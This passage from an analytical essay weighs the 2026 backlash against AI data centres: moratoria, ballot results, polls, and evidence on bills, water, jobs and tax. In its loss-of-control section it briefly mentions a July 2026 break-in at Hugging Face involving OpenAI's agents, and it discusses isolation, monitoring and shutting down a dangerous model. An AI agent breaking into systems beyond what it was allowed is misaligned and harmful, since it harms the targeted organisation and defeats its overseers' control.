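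Even when one project is stopped, another may follow. In Aurora, Colorado, residents fought Trident, a 500-megawatt data centre that could have received up to $39 million in tax rebates. The council rejected a moratorium in August 2026 and again in October. It unanimously approved one on November 23, the evening the mayor announced that the developer had abandoned Trident. But Microsoft had applied to build another data centre nearby hours before the moratorium took effect, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

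### What opponents have achieved

The most widely quoted measure of opponents' success is Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects blocked or delayed in early 2026. Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026* (2026) identifies the compiler as 10a Labs, a firm that researches AI and tests it for weaknesses. The firm has tracked disputes since 2023. Its total includes both cancelled projects and projects that may only have started late.

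Understanding AI reports that Heatmap, which counted only cancellations, found more than 25 data centre projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, and that 40 per cent of the projects that met such opposition were cancelled. Some of those developers might have given up anyway for lack of power or money. Others moved their projects. One withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north.

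Voters have removed officials who supported data centres, but this has not always stopped construction. In Festus they voted out every council member who was running for re-election and had voted for a data centre, but the project is going ahead for now, according to The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats*. In Utah's June primaries the president of the state senate and two local commissioners lost after helping to approve a 62-square-mile site. After a company proposed a 247,000-square-foot data centre in Monterey Park, California, residents voted to ban such buildings permanently, which The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026) describes as the first ban of its kind in an American city.

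By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Statewide pauses have been harder to win. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in May, and in July the governor paused state permits for the largest sites. Some lawmakers still think the governor's pause is too weak, and by early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

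Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had courted the industry for years, stopped new data centre permits in August while regulators studied the effects on the grid and water supply. The pause lasted about three months, though an automated system kept issuing permits for about a month. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the pause right after the November election. Hinojosa won, and the state resumed issuing permits while Abbott was still in office. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that one went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre with its own gas-fired power station. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium in January.

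### The November elections

By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres on November 3 and chose the more restrictive side in 46. Other trackers counted 41 or 45 measures, probably because they classified them differently, but they also found that the restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. In the median contest the restrictive side won about 77 per cent of the vote.

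Residents rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). People are most likely to collect signatures where a project has already angered their neighbours, so these results don't show that 77 per cent of Americans would vote the same way.

The restrictive side did best when the question was concrete. It averaged 81 per cent in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres in their area and 79 per cent in votes on a particular project. It averaged 51 per cent on general rules that did not mention data centres, such as requiring public votes on all big developments. Lundry concludes that voters say no to a data centre they can picture. But general rules can also restrict housing and factories, so some people may have opposed them for reasons unrelated to data centres.

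Many of the measures were also narrower than headlines about a national ban suggested. Fourteen banned only data centres above a certain size or power use, mostly 25 megawatts, and seven were temporary pauses in Maine. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval. New limits could benefit the owners of existing data centres, who would face less competition and could charge higher rents.

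Candidates who attacked data centres also did well. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". It is less clear whether the issue decided these races. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a late-October poll by TrueDot.ai, only 3 per cent of voters named data centres as their most important issue.

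An experiment in the TrueDot poll, which OpenAI paid for, helps to explain the gap. Half of the 1,952 respondents were asked how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". The other half could first say that these positions had no influence, and only 33 per cent of them answered "a lot" or "some". Exit polls without this first step may therefore exaggerate an issue's influence.

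Lundry argues that the election was about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of it voters could see and reject. People can vote down a campus they expect to raise their power bill, which they can't do with grocery prices. In this version of the leverage explanation, AI hardly matters. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a link between views on AI and views on data centres. In its exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

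AI stocks lost trillions of dollars after the election, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The industry responded mainly to the complaint about costs. On November 5 OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and to do more to protect the environment. It also asked lawmakers for rules on responsible investment. Hobsbawm's machine-breakers attacked equipment to win better pay, and opponents of data centres have so far won a similar kind of concession. None of these promises would slow AI development.

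### One demand for many grievances

People can support a pause without agreeing on why they want one. In June 2026 more than 520 organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on very large data centres, more than twice as many as had signed a similar letter by the previous December. The signers listed in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) include Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter rules on banks. The table shows the main groups within the wider opposition, and its last column is an inference from what each group complains about.

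| Opponents | Main grievance | What might satisfy them without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Households with high bills | Other customers pay for grid upgrades | A rule that developers pay the full cost |
| Farmers and rural residents | Loss of land, water and quiet | A different site |
| Environmental groups | Emissions and water use | Clean power and strict limits on water |
| Black-led groups, as in Memphis | Pollution, and no say in where it goes | A binding local vote |
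| Unions | Employers who impose AI or replace staff with it | Contracts that limit the use of AI |
| Critics of surveillance and military AI | What the computers are for | Bans on particular uses |
| Conservatives critical of the technology industry | Companies that override communities | Local control and stricter rules on AI |
| People worried about extinction | Superintelligence and loss of control | An enforceable limit on AI development |

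Some of these grievances have little to do with data centres themselves. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has endorsed a national moratorium on construction, partly because administrators keep signing multimillion-dollar contracts with AI companies. A moratorium would not cancel those contracts, but professors have no comparable means of stopping them. Religious opponents can point to the pope, who has warned that technology must serve humanity, as Mural notes.

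The conservative group Humans First fits the leverage explanation particularly well. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) describes it as seeking stricter rules on AI. On July 18 it organised more than 140 data centre demonstrations in about 40 states. Yet the complaints Techstrong.it lists from protesters were about water, electricity, the environment, secret permits and doubtful economic benefits. The organisers apparently wanted to influence AI policy and chose data centres because the issue would draw protesters.

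Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on March 25 that contains this kind of bargain. It would ban data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Neighbours would get relief from construction, while campaigners on jobs, children's safety and extinction would have something to trade for the laws they want. The bill has little chance in the present Congress. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends that any such law leave state and local authority intact, so that a weak national deal could not remove the local powers the campaigns depend on.

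A pause also postpones the argument about what should follow it. In New Mexico, four Democratic lawmakers proposed a statewide moratorium in July, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By September the party's candidate for governor, who went on to win, had adopted the idea. Nathan Small, a legislator and early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, also adopted it. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, told KRWG (*New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026) that such supporters were taking over the campaign to dilute it. Small said he was responding to constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water. Both may be right, since a demand that almost anyone can support is also easy for a reluctant politician to adopt.

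### Whether AI safety campaigners should join

People who campaign against catastrophic risks from AI have not settled on one policy. In Britain, the group PauseAI organised a protest in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI will cause human extinction, complained afterwards that it was a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". In San Francisco the next month, about 200 people joined Stop the AI Race, then the largest AI safety protest in American history. Some were delighted to have Sanders on their side, but the organisers wanted companies such as Anthropic, whose employees they hoped to persuade, to pause the development of AI models, not the construction of data centres.

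The main argument for joining the push for a data centre moratorium is that it could give people more time and make the idea of slowing AI respectable. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay that mostly opposes the plan, concedes that a freeze of six to twelve months might delay important decisions until there is a better president. It would prefer that the bill make a pause thinkable in Washington but not pass. Masley, a blogger who fears advanced AI but spends much of his time correcting false claims about data centres, thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if strict export controls also kept China from catching up.

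Masley argues against joining local opposition to data centres mainly because he thinks it is ineffective. Companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, and to his knowledge local opponents have not blocked any of them. He argues that blocking other sites mostly moves the data centres used to answer users' questions, or makes AI more expensive without making new models less dangerous. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked centres elsewhere.

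That estimate is for a single state, and it would not capture the effect of many states refusing at once or of investors losing confidence, as they seemed to after the November election. A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, an online discussion, objected that rich companies would pay more for permission. Garimella's account of local disputes suggests that this often fails, because residents take a larger offer as a sign that the company is hiding something.

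Masley also worries that voters who see a ban on data centres as the toughest position on AI may feel that a politician who supports it has dealt with the problem, and lose interest in laws about the models. One reason to doubt this is that the AI Policy Institute's guardrails had public support and led many opponents to accept a data centre. Masley's other concern, which is harder to answer, is that safety campaigners who repeat exaggerated claims about water would lose credibility when they ask people to believe something as strange as a machine takeover. They could avoid this by joining the campaigns without repeating the claims.

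### Disputes before ChatGPT

The Dutch town of Zeewolde had a dispute much like the American ones before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In December 2021 its council approved a huge Meta data centre on farmland. Opponents objected to losing the land and to giving so much renewable electricity to one American company. In February 2022 the national government paused new permits for the largest data centres, and in March a local party that opposed the project won the council election. Meta suspended the plan that month and abandoned it in July.

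The Zeewolde data centre was to serve users of Facebook and Meta's other platforms, and fear of AI played little or no part in the dispute. Dislike of a rich technology company and the loss of farmland may have contributed. The case therefore shows that people will use a council election to stop a data centre even if they do not fear AI.

In Ireland, the main limit on data centres was the electricity supply. They used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2023, and from 2022 the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. The public argument was mostly about power shortages and climate targets. South Dublin councillors voted in 2022 to stop new data centres, but the national government overruled them. As in West Virginia, local opponents could block data centres only if higher authorities allowed it.

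### People with no project nearby

Leverage explains why so many protests take place at planning meetings and so few outside the offices where companies decide to release models. It doesn't explain as well why people rarely protest against many of the factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centres. These factories also need land and permits, but many face almost no opposition, according to a *Wired* report that Understanding AI cites. People who wanted to obstruct AI wherever they could would oppose them too. The factories bring more permanent jobs than data centres do, which supports the local-cost explanation, although residents may also not know what a factory makes or connect it with AI.

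Answering a poll does not stop a data centre from being built, so leverage cannot explain why people with no project nearby tell pollsters they are opposed. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in the state and 65 per cent in their own town. Opposition may rise closer to home because people have more power over their own town or because they have more to lose there. Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking about two otherwise identical nearby data centres, one that residents can stop and one that only the state can stop.

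Some people act against data centres even when no project is planned in their area. Local governments adopt rules both after receiving a proposal and because they fear one, according to Mural. In Wilmington, about 80 per cent of voters in a referendum voted to overturn the rezoning, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. They may have wanted to keep the next developer out, and the same motive can explain why a town without a project votes for a ban.

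When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills, 15 per cent harms from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. Asked what had affected their vote, 28 per cent chose "politicians aren't listening" and 23 per cent chose the data centres. Being ignored may be a separate grievance for these voters. This fits Sandman's view that a risk upsets people more when others control it.

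## What the focus on data centres gets right and leaves out

When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, higher electricity bills came first. By then researchers had begun to measure how data centres affect bills, water supplies, jobs and taxes, so most of the local complaints can be checked.

### Electricity bills

A large new data centre can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a data centre that pays its share of the wires and power stations leaves less for everyone else to cover. But if demand grows faster than companies can build power stations, every buyer pays more.

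Until 2024 the first effect may have been the stronger one. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data centres lowered the average American household's rates by about 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Developers may choose places where they expect cheap electricity, which would distort a simple comparison of states. The researchers therefore predicted each state's data centre growth from the length of highway it received in a 1947 federal plan. They argue that, among states of similar population and output, this length affects electricity prices only through data centres. That is debatable, because highways also attract warehouses and factories. The plan is also only a weak predictor of data centre growth. The researchers warn that limits on new supply could reverse the effect. Two of the three work for the Electric Power Research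 Institute, which power companies largely fund.

In some regions it has probably reversed. PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available at times of peak demand. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres caused $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of the charges from the last four auctions. Analysts disagree about the causes of the increase in the first of these auctions. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* attributes nearly two-thirds of it to data centres. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review that the industry's Data Center Coalition paid for, attributes about half to all growth in demand.

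Utility Dive reports that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the costs in PJM's December 2025 auction, including $6.2 billion for centres that developers had yet to build. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) concludes that market rules caused the price shock, rather than demand itself, because similar growth has not had the same effect in regions that pay generators only for the electricity they deliver. Watten told Fortune (2026) that if the forecast centres never open, the remaining customers will have to pay for the infrastructure built to supply those centres.

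Three other estimates vary widely. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* describes a preliminary study of 42 utilities, in which data centres explained about 4 per cent of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that electricity prices rise 5 per cent after a data centre opens, in the areas where the effect is measurable. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate that household prices in Texas would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer half of the year if developers built all 371 announced projects by 2030.

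The next table converts the estimates into a monthly bill for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. It assumes a starting price of 17 cents where a study gives only a percentage, and it assumes that suppliers pass on all of PJM's wholesale increase.

| Estimate | Where and when | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2019–2024 | About −$10 |
| Market Business News | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | +$1.70 |
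| Georgia Tech | Counties where the effect is measurable | About +$8.50, using the average for all customers |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, January–June 2026 | Up to +$11 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas in 2030, summer half of the year | +$16, or +$9 with gas plants beside the data centres |

Geoff Doyle of Oneonta blamed data centres when his electricity bill doubled, but a Cornell University study found no significant change in wholesale electricity prices in his state in 2025. It found increases of almost 20 per cent in part of California and nearly 17 per cent around Dallas, but even these would not double anyone's bill.

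The Cornell researchers also examined who pays for new power lines. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of the spending on four large grids in 2025 but paid about $3 billion. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion, an overpayment of at least $12.5 billion. The data centres' shortfall could explain only about $5 billion of that. The rest must have come from other customers and from billing formulas based on past consumption. Beer and colleagues had found no evidence in May that other customers subsidised data centres, but their review relied mostly on data from earlier years.

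The complaint about electricity costs is among the best supported, but a local ban does little to address it. Residents of New Jersey and Pennsylvania helped pay for power lines that data centres in Virginia needed. Blocking some projects may not help much either. In the Texas model, wholesale costs rose by 1.12 cents with every announced project and still rose by 0.67 cents with only a quarter of the capacity.

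### Water

Data centres use little of US water. Bluefield Research, a market research firm, estimated their 2025 use at about 39 billion gallons, compared with 59 billion for chip factories and 533 billion for food and drink manufacturers. Leaking pipes lose about 2,500 billion gallons a year. Virginia's legislative auditors found that 83 per cent of the state's data centres each use no more water than a large office building.

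But a national total is a poor guide to water use in a particular town. Pacific Institute's *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* reports that individual centres use from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day, and a typical one evaporates or otherwise consumes 74 per cent of what it takes. In The Dalles, a drought-prone town in Oregon, Google's data centres consumed about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 per cent of the city's total, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026).

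Annual figures can also hide the strain on a small water system, because data centres need the most water for cooling on the hottest days, when other customers also use more. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech estimate that data centres could require 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of extra peak capacity by 2030, roughly New York City's normal daily supply (reported by Danelski). Communities would have to spend billions of dollars on pipes and treatment plants to meet demand on those few days.

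A town can ask for cooling that uses no water, but this can increase electricity demand. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) cites a company's figure that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana campuses cuts electricity demand during summer peaks by 25 to 35 per cent compared with dry cooling, and therefore treats water as useful to the grid. Power stations need water as well. ITIF (2026) cites an estimate that generating the electricity for data centres consumes about 12 times as much water as cooling them. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) treats these two uses of water as separate problems, since the power station may be far from the town that is worried about its wells.

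### Noise and air pollution

The evidence on noise and air pollution is weaker. George Mason University's *Health implications of the rapid rise of data centers in Virginia* describes an exploratory assessment that lists both among the ways data centres may affect health. This makes the concern plausible but doesn't show how many people are ill.

Noise from a single source in the open falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a house 200 metres from a set of cooling fans receives about 12 decibels more than one 800 metres away. County averages and polls of people within five miles will miss the few households kept awake by the noise. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 people on their main environmental concern about data centres. Only 5 per cent chose noise, while more than 45 per cent chose electricity use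 and 27 per cent chose water use.

Air pollution from a data centre depends on where its electricity comes from. A centre that runs on the grid burns diesel on site only when its operator tests the backup generators or the power fails. Some operators who can't get a grid connection soon enough install gas turbines, which Clark and colleagues say tend to degrade local air quality. This can set neighbours, who breathe the exhaust, against other customers, who pay less for electricity. In the Texas model, allowing gas plants beside data centres reduced the rise in household prices from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, and the cheapest plan put them at 44 of 51 locations.

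### Jobs and tax revenue

Opponents are right that data centres employ few people, but wrong if they say the centres have no effect on local jobs. Bahar and Wright studied about 1,500 data centres for their Brookings article. Counties that attract data centres were already growing faster than others, so the two researchers compared places where a large centre opened with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. They estimated a gain of 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county and no rise in wages. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, which makes the modest result more credible.

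In their Georgia Tech study, Yue and Zeng found larger gains, with employment up 3.5 per cent and wages up 5 per cent in the host county. In a county with 50,000 jobs, that would mean 1,750 more, about ten times the Brookings figure. The estimates may differ partly because the Brookings one is based on data processing and telecommunications, while total employment also includes builders and restaurant staff. Yue and Zeng found the gains only in metropolitan counties. Rural counties saw a small fall in unemployment but no measurable growth in jobs or businesses, since contractors and specialists came from elsewhere. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) also found lasting gains in employment, along with higher house prices, more water use and, later, higher electricity prices.

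House prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent in the Brookings study. That counts against the fear that a data centre lowers property values across a county, but a county average can't show what happened to the prices of the houses closest to it.

Tax revenue is the best argument for accepting a data centre. In Loudoun County the industry supplied 38 per cent of general fund revenue in early 2025, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*, and the county was able to propose its largest tax cut in at least a decade. States have done less well. Bloomberg Government reports that Virginia gave up $1.6 billion through its sales tax exemption for data centres in the 2025 fiscal year, about 16 times the early projections. Texas expected to lose $130 million but lost more than $1 billion. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks,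 study says* (2026) reports that 14 states do not disclose their losses.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) objects to calling data centres' sales tax exemptions subsidies, because states usually exempt business equipment from that tax. Estimates of the lost revenue are also upper limits, since some centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. This matters less for the largest companies, because Bahar and Wright found that incentives made up about 2 per cent of construction investment in the counties where those companies build, and that power, land and fibre determined the location. In counties with centres that rent space to other firms, the share was 62 per cent, and those centres brought fewer jobs.

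### Whether better comparisons change minds

If people opposed data centres mainly because they misjudged these amounts, putting the amounts in proportion should reduce their opposition. Clark and Halsey tested this in their December 2025 survey. All 2,247 voters read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water to train an AI model in July 2022, and that it used about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity that month. One third read nothing more. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. The last third read instead that the electricity would power 100,000 homes, or a new aluminium smelter, for a month.

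The comparisons made little difference to how many people opposed a local data centre. With about 750 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a change of three or four points, but it would probably have detected a large one.

Facts may still matter to opponents. The experiment used comparisons that could cancel each other out, since seven golf courses may sound trivial and 100,000 homes may sound alarming. It also didn't tell participants how the centre would affect their own bills or wells, which is what a worried resident would want to know. The result mainly suggests that companies are unlikely to win people over by comparing data centres to golf courses.

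### What fewer buildings would do about superintelligence

People who fear superintelligence have a plausible reason to oppose data centres, since more computing tends to mean more capable models. But a moratorium on new data centres limits the growth of computing and leaves existing ones in use. Companies could still put faster chips into old buildings, and could use more of their capacity for training and less for answering users. They can also rent from one another. Clark and colleagues report that Anthropic pays $15 billion a year to use data centres that SpaceX owns.

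More efficient methods also reduce the effect of a moratorium. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year, and better methods triple what it can do with the same computers each year. Its effective computing grows sixfold a year. If a moratorium somehow froze the hardware entirely, effective computing would still triple each year, and the company would need about 1.6 years to make the progress it now makes in one. These rates are illustrative. The true delay would be longer if researchers need more chips to discover better methods, and shorter if the company still got some new chips.

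If only some places paused construction, projects would move elsewhere, which is Masley's objection to local bans. According to Clark and Halsey, large operators prefer expanding existing campuses to finding new sites, and their main obstacle is connecting to the grid rather than getting local approval. A one-year pause would not delay a project that cannot get power for three years. The US Navy has invited companies to build on its bases, and other countries would compete for the projects American towns refused.

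Schneier on Security points out that local opponents have had most success against speculative, early proposals. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but the settlement of a lawsuit let developers build it. A national moratorium would stop many projects from moving elsewhere in the United States, but not from moving abroad.

### What fewer buildings would do about jobs

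A moratorium on data centres would protect jobs only if it made computing scarce, the scarcity made AI more expensive or harder to obtain, and employers then kept workers they would otherwise replace.

The first two steps could hold for a while, because vacancies in data centres are at a record low. The last step is doubtful. Suppose an AI system uses $2 of computing to do an hour of work that an employer now pays someone $30 to do. If a shortage tripled the price of computing, the employer would still save $24 an hour. The shortage would put off people who make comic pictures or chat for fun long before it put off a company replacing its call centre. It would give more protection to workers whose jobs AI can do only at great expense, and to those whose replacement needs a model that nobody has trained yet.

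Smaller models weaken the link further. Schneier on Security describes Chinese laboratories making advanced models cheaper to run, and users running models on their own computers and phones. Work done by a model on an office laptop doesn't depend on a nearby data centre. A pause could still give workers time if governments used it for retraining or new rules on layoffs, but it would also end some construction work immediately.

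### What fewer buildings would do about loss of control

A moratorium would reduce the risk of loss of control only if the resulting shortage of computing slowed the training of more capable models, and companies or governments used the extra time to make those models safer. The first step could fail for the reasons already given, and nothing in a moratorium requires the second. A company short of computers might even cut back on safety tests, though it might equally delay a release.

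Another gap is that a ban on new buildings would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents ran on computers that already existed. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it. Conditions on how companies use AI, like the guardrails in the AI Policy Institute's poll, address the danger more directly than limits on the number of buildings do.

Large data centres may make a dangerous model easier to find and stop, because a government can inspect a few dozen campuses and an operator can cut their power. That would be much harder if the model were running on thousands of private machines. People who fear loss of control therefore have some reason to prefer a few supervised sites to many scattered ones, at least while the most capable models need large sites.

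The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is meant to supply the missing step by tying the end of the pause to new laws, so most of its benefit would come from those laws. If Congress passed weak ones, construction could resume with little change in the risk.

### Whether the symbol distracts people

In their Schneier on Security essay, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept most of the local complaints about data centres. But they object that AI companies want much more than permits. The companies want the income of whole industries, such as software, law, teaching and medicine, and the political influence that comes with it. They could lose a good share of their data centre proposals without much harm. While opponents spend months on zoning disputes, nobody limits how hospitals and employers use AI, or how much the companies spend on elections. Schneier and Sanders think this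 suits the companies, and they want opponents to go on to demand state regulation, taxes on AI computing and publicly owned AI.

One argument for focusing on data centres is that few people would join a campaign against "concentration of power" without a nearby example of it, like the proposal that filled a planning meeting in Howell Township. Residents who fight a data centre learn about corporate power when they find out who owns it, who gets the tax break and which officials signed a secrecy agreement. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue that companies' need for sites, electricity and permits also gives regions new leverage to demand lasting local investment, which the standard deal does not provide.

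Virginia's new data centre tax gives this reply some support. After a budget dispute over the sales tax exemption, legislators kept the exemption but began taxing data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could raise $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. The new tax is close to the tax on computing that Schneier and Sanders want, but it also applies to centres that have nothing to do with AI, and it recovers well under half of what the exemption costs.

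Other gains have been less binding. In July the White House expanded a voluntary pledge that large operators will pay for the power supply they need. A House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for their own costs, as HEC Paris reports. Both measures address electricity costs, and neither would help a patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse a claim or a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects. Those harms have no building for people to oppose, so a movement organised around sites is likely to miss them.

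### Misinformation and real grievances

The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* contends that hostility to data centres "mostly rests on misinformation and social panic". It points to Loudoun County, one of the richest in the country, which has had data centres for decades without noticeable harm. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls data centres "poor scapegoats" for rising electricity bills, and ITIF describes water as a convenient focus for wider opposition to AI. These arguments have real evidence behind them. Data centres did not obviously raise household electricity rates before 2024, and their water use is small at the national level.

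But Loudoun is a poor guide to the places where developers now want to build. It is a wealthy suburb with a dense economy, where data centres tend to bring jobs, and the industry pays over a third of its general budget. A rural county may gain few jobs and lose revenue to a tax exemption. AEI also concedes that its findings about past electricity prices may not hold in future, and PJM's charges since then suggest that they don't. Officials have also made large errors in forecasting lost tax revenue.

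Some people who want more data centres also reject the charge of panic. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026), Third Way's report on its conversations with voters, argues that the country needs to build them to compete with China, but calls residents' concerns legitimate. One participant in its online group of 100 swing voters described construction that had already flooded land and washed out roads. The group's doubts about the promised benefits also fit the rural results from Georgia Tech.

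The Federalist's *Opposition To Data Centers Isn't What The Tech Right Thinks It Is* criticises the dismissive tone for a different reason. It grants that data centres in Quincy, Washington, lowered property taxes and helped to pay for a school, a hospital and a library, but argues that such facts will persuade nobody. Like Mimi Panitch in Holyoke, it traces the distrust of AI to people's experience of smartphones and social media, whereas executives would rather discuss tax revenue and water because those questions have answers.

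The article may be right about opponents who fear AI, and a company that offers them only quieter fans has not addressed that fear. But the article goes too far in saying that water and bills are not why people really object. Residents of The Dalles, for example, have a measurable reason to ask about their water.
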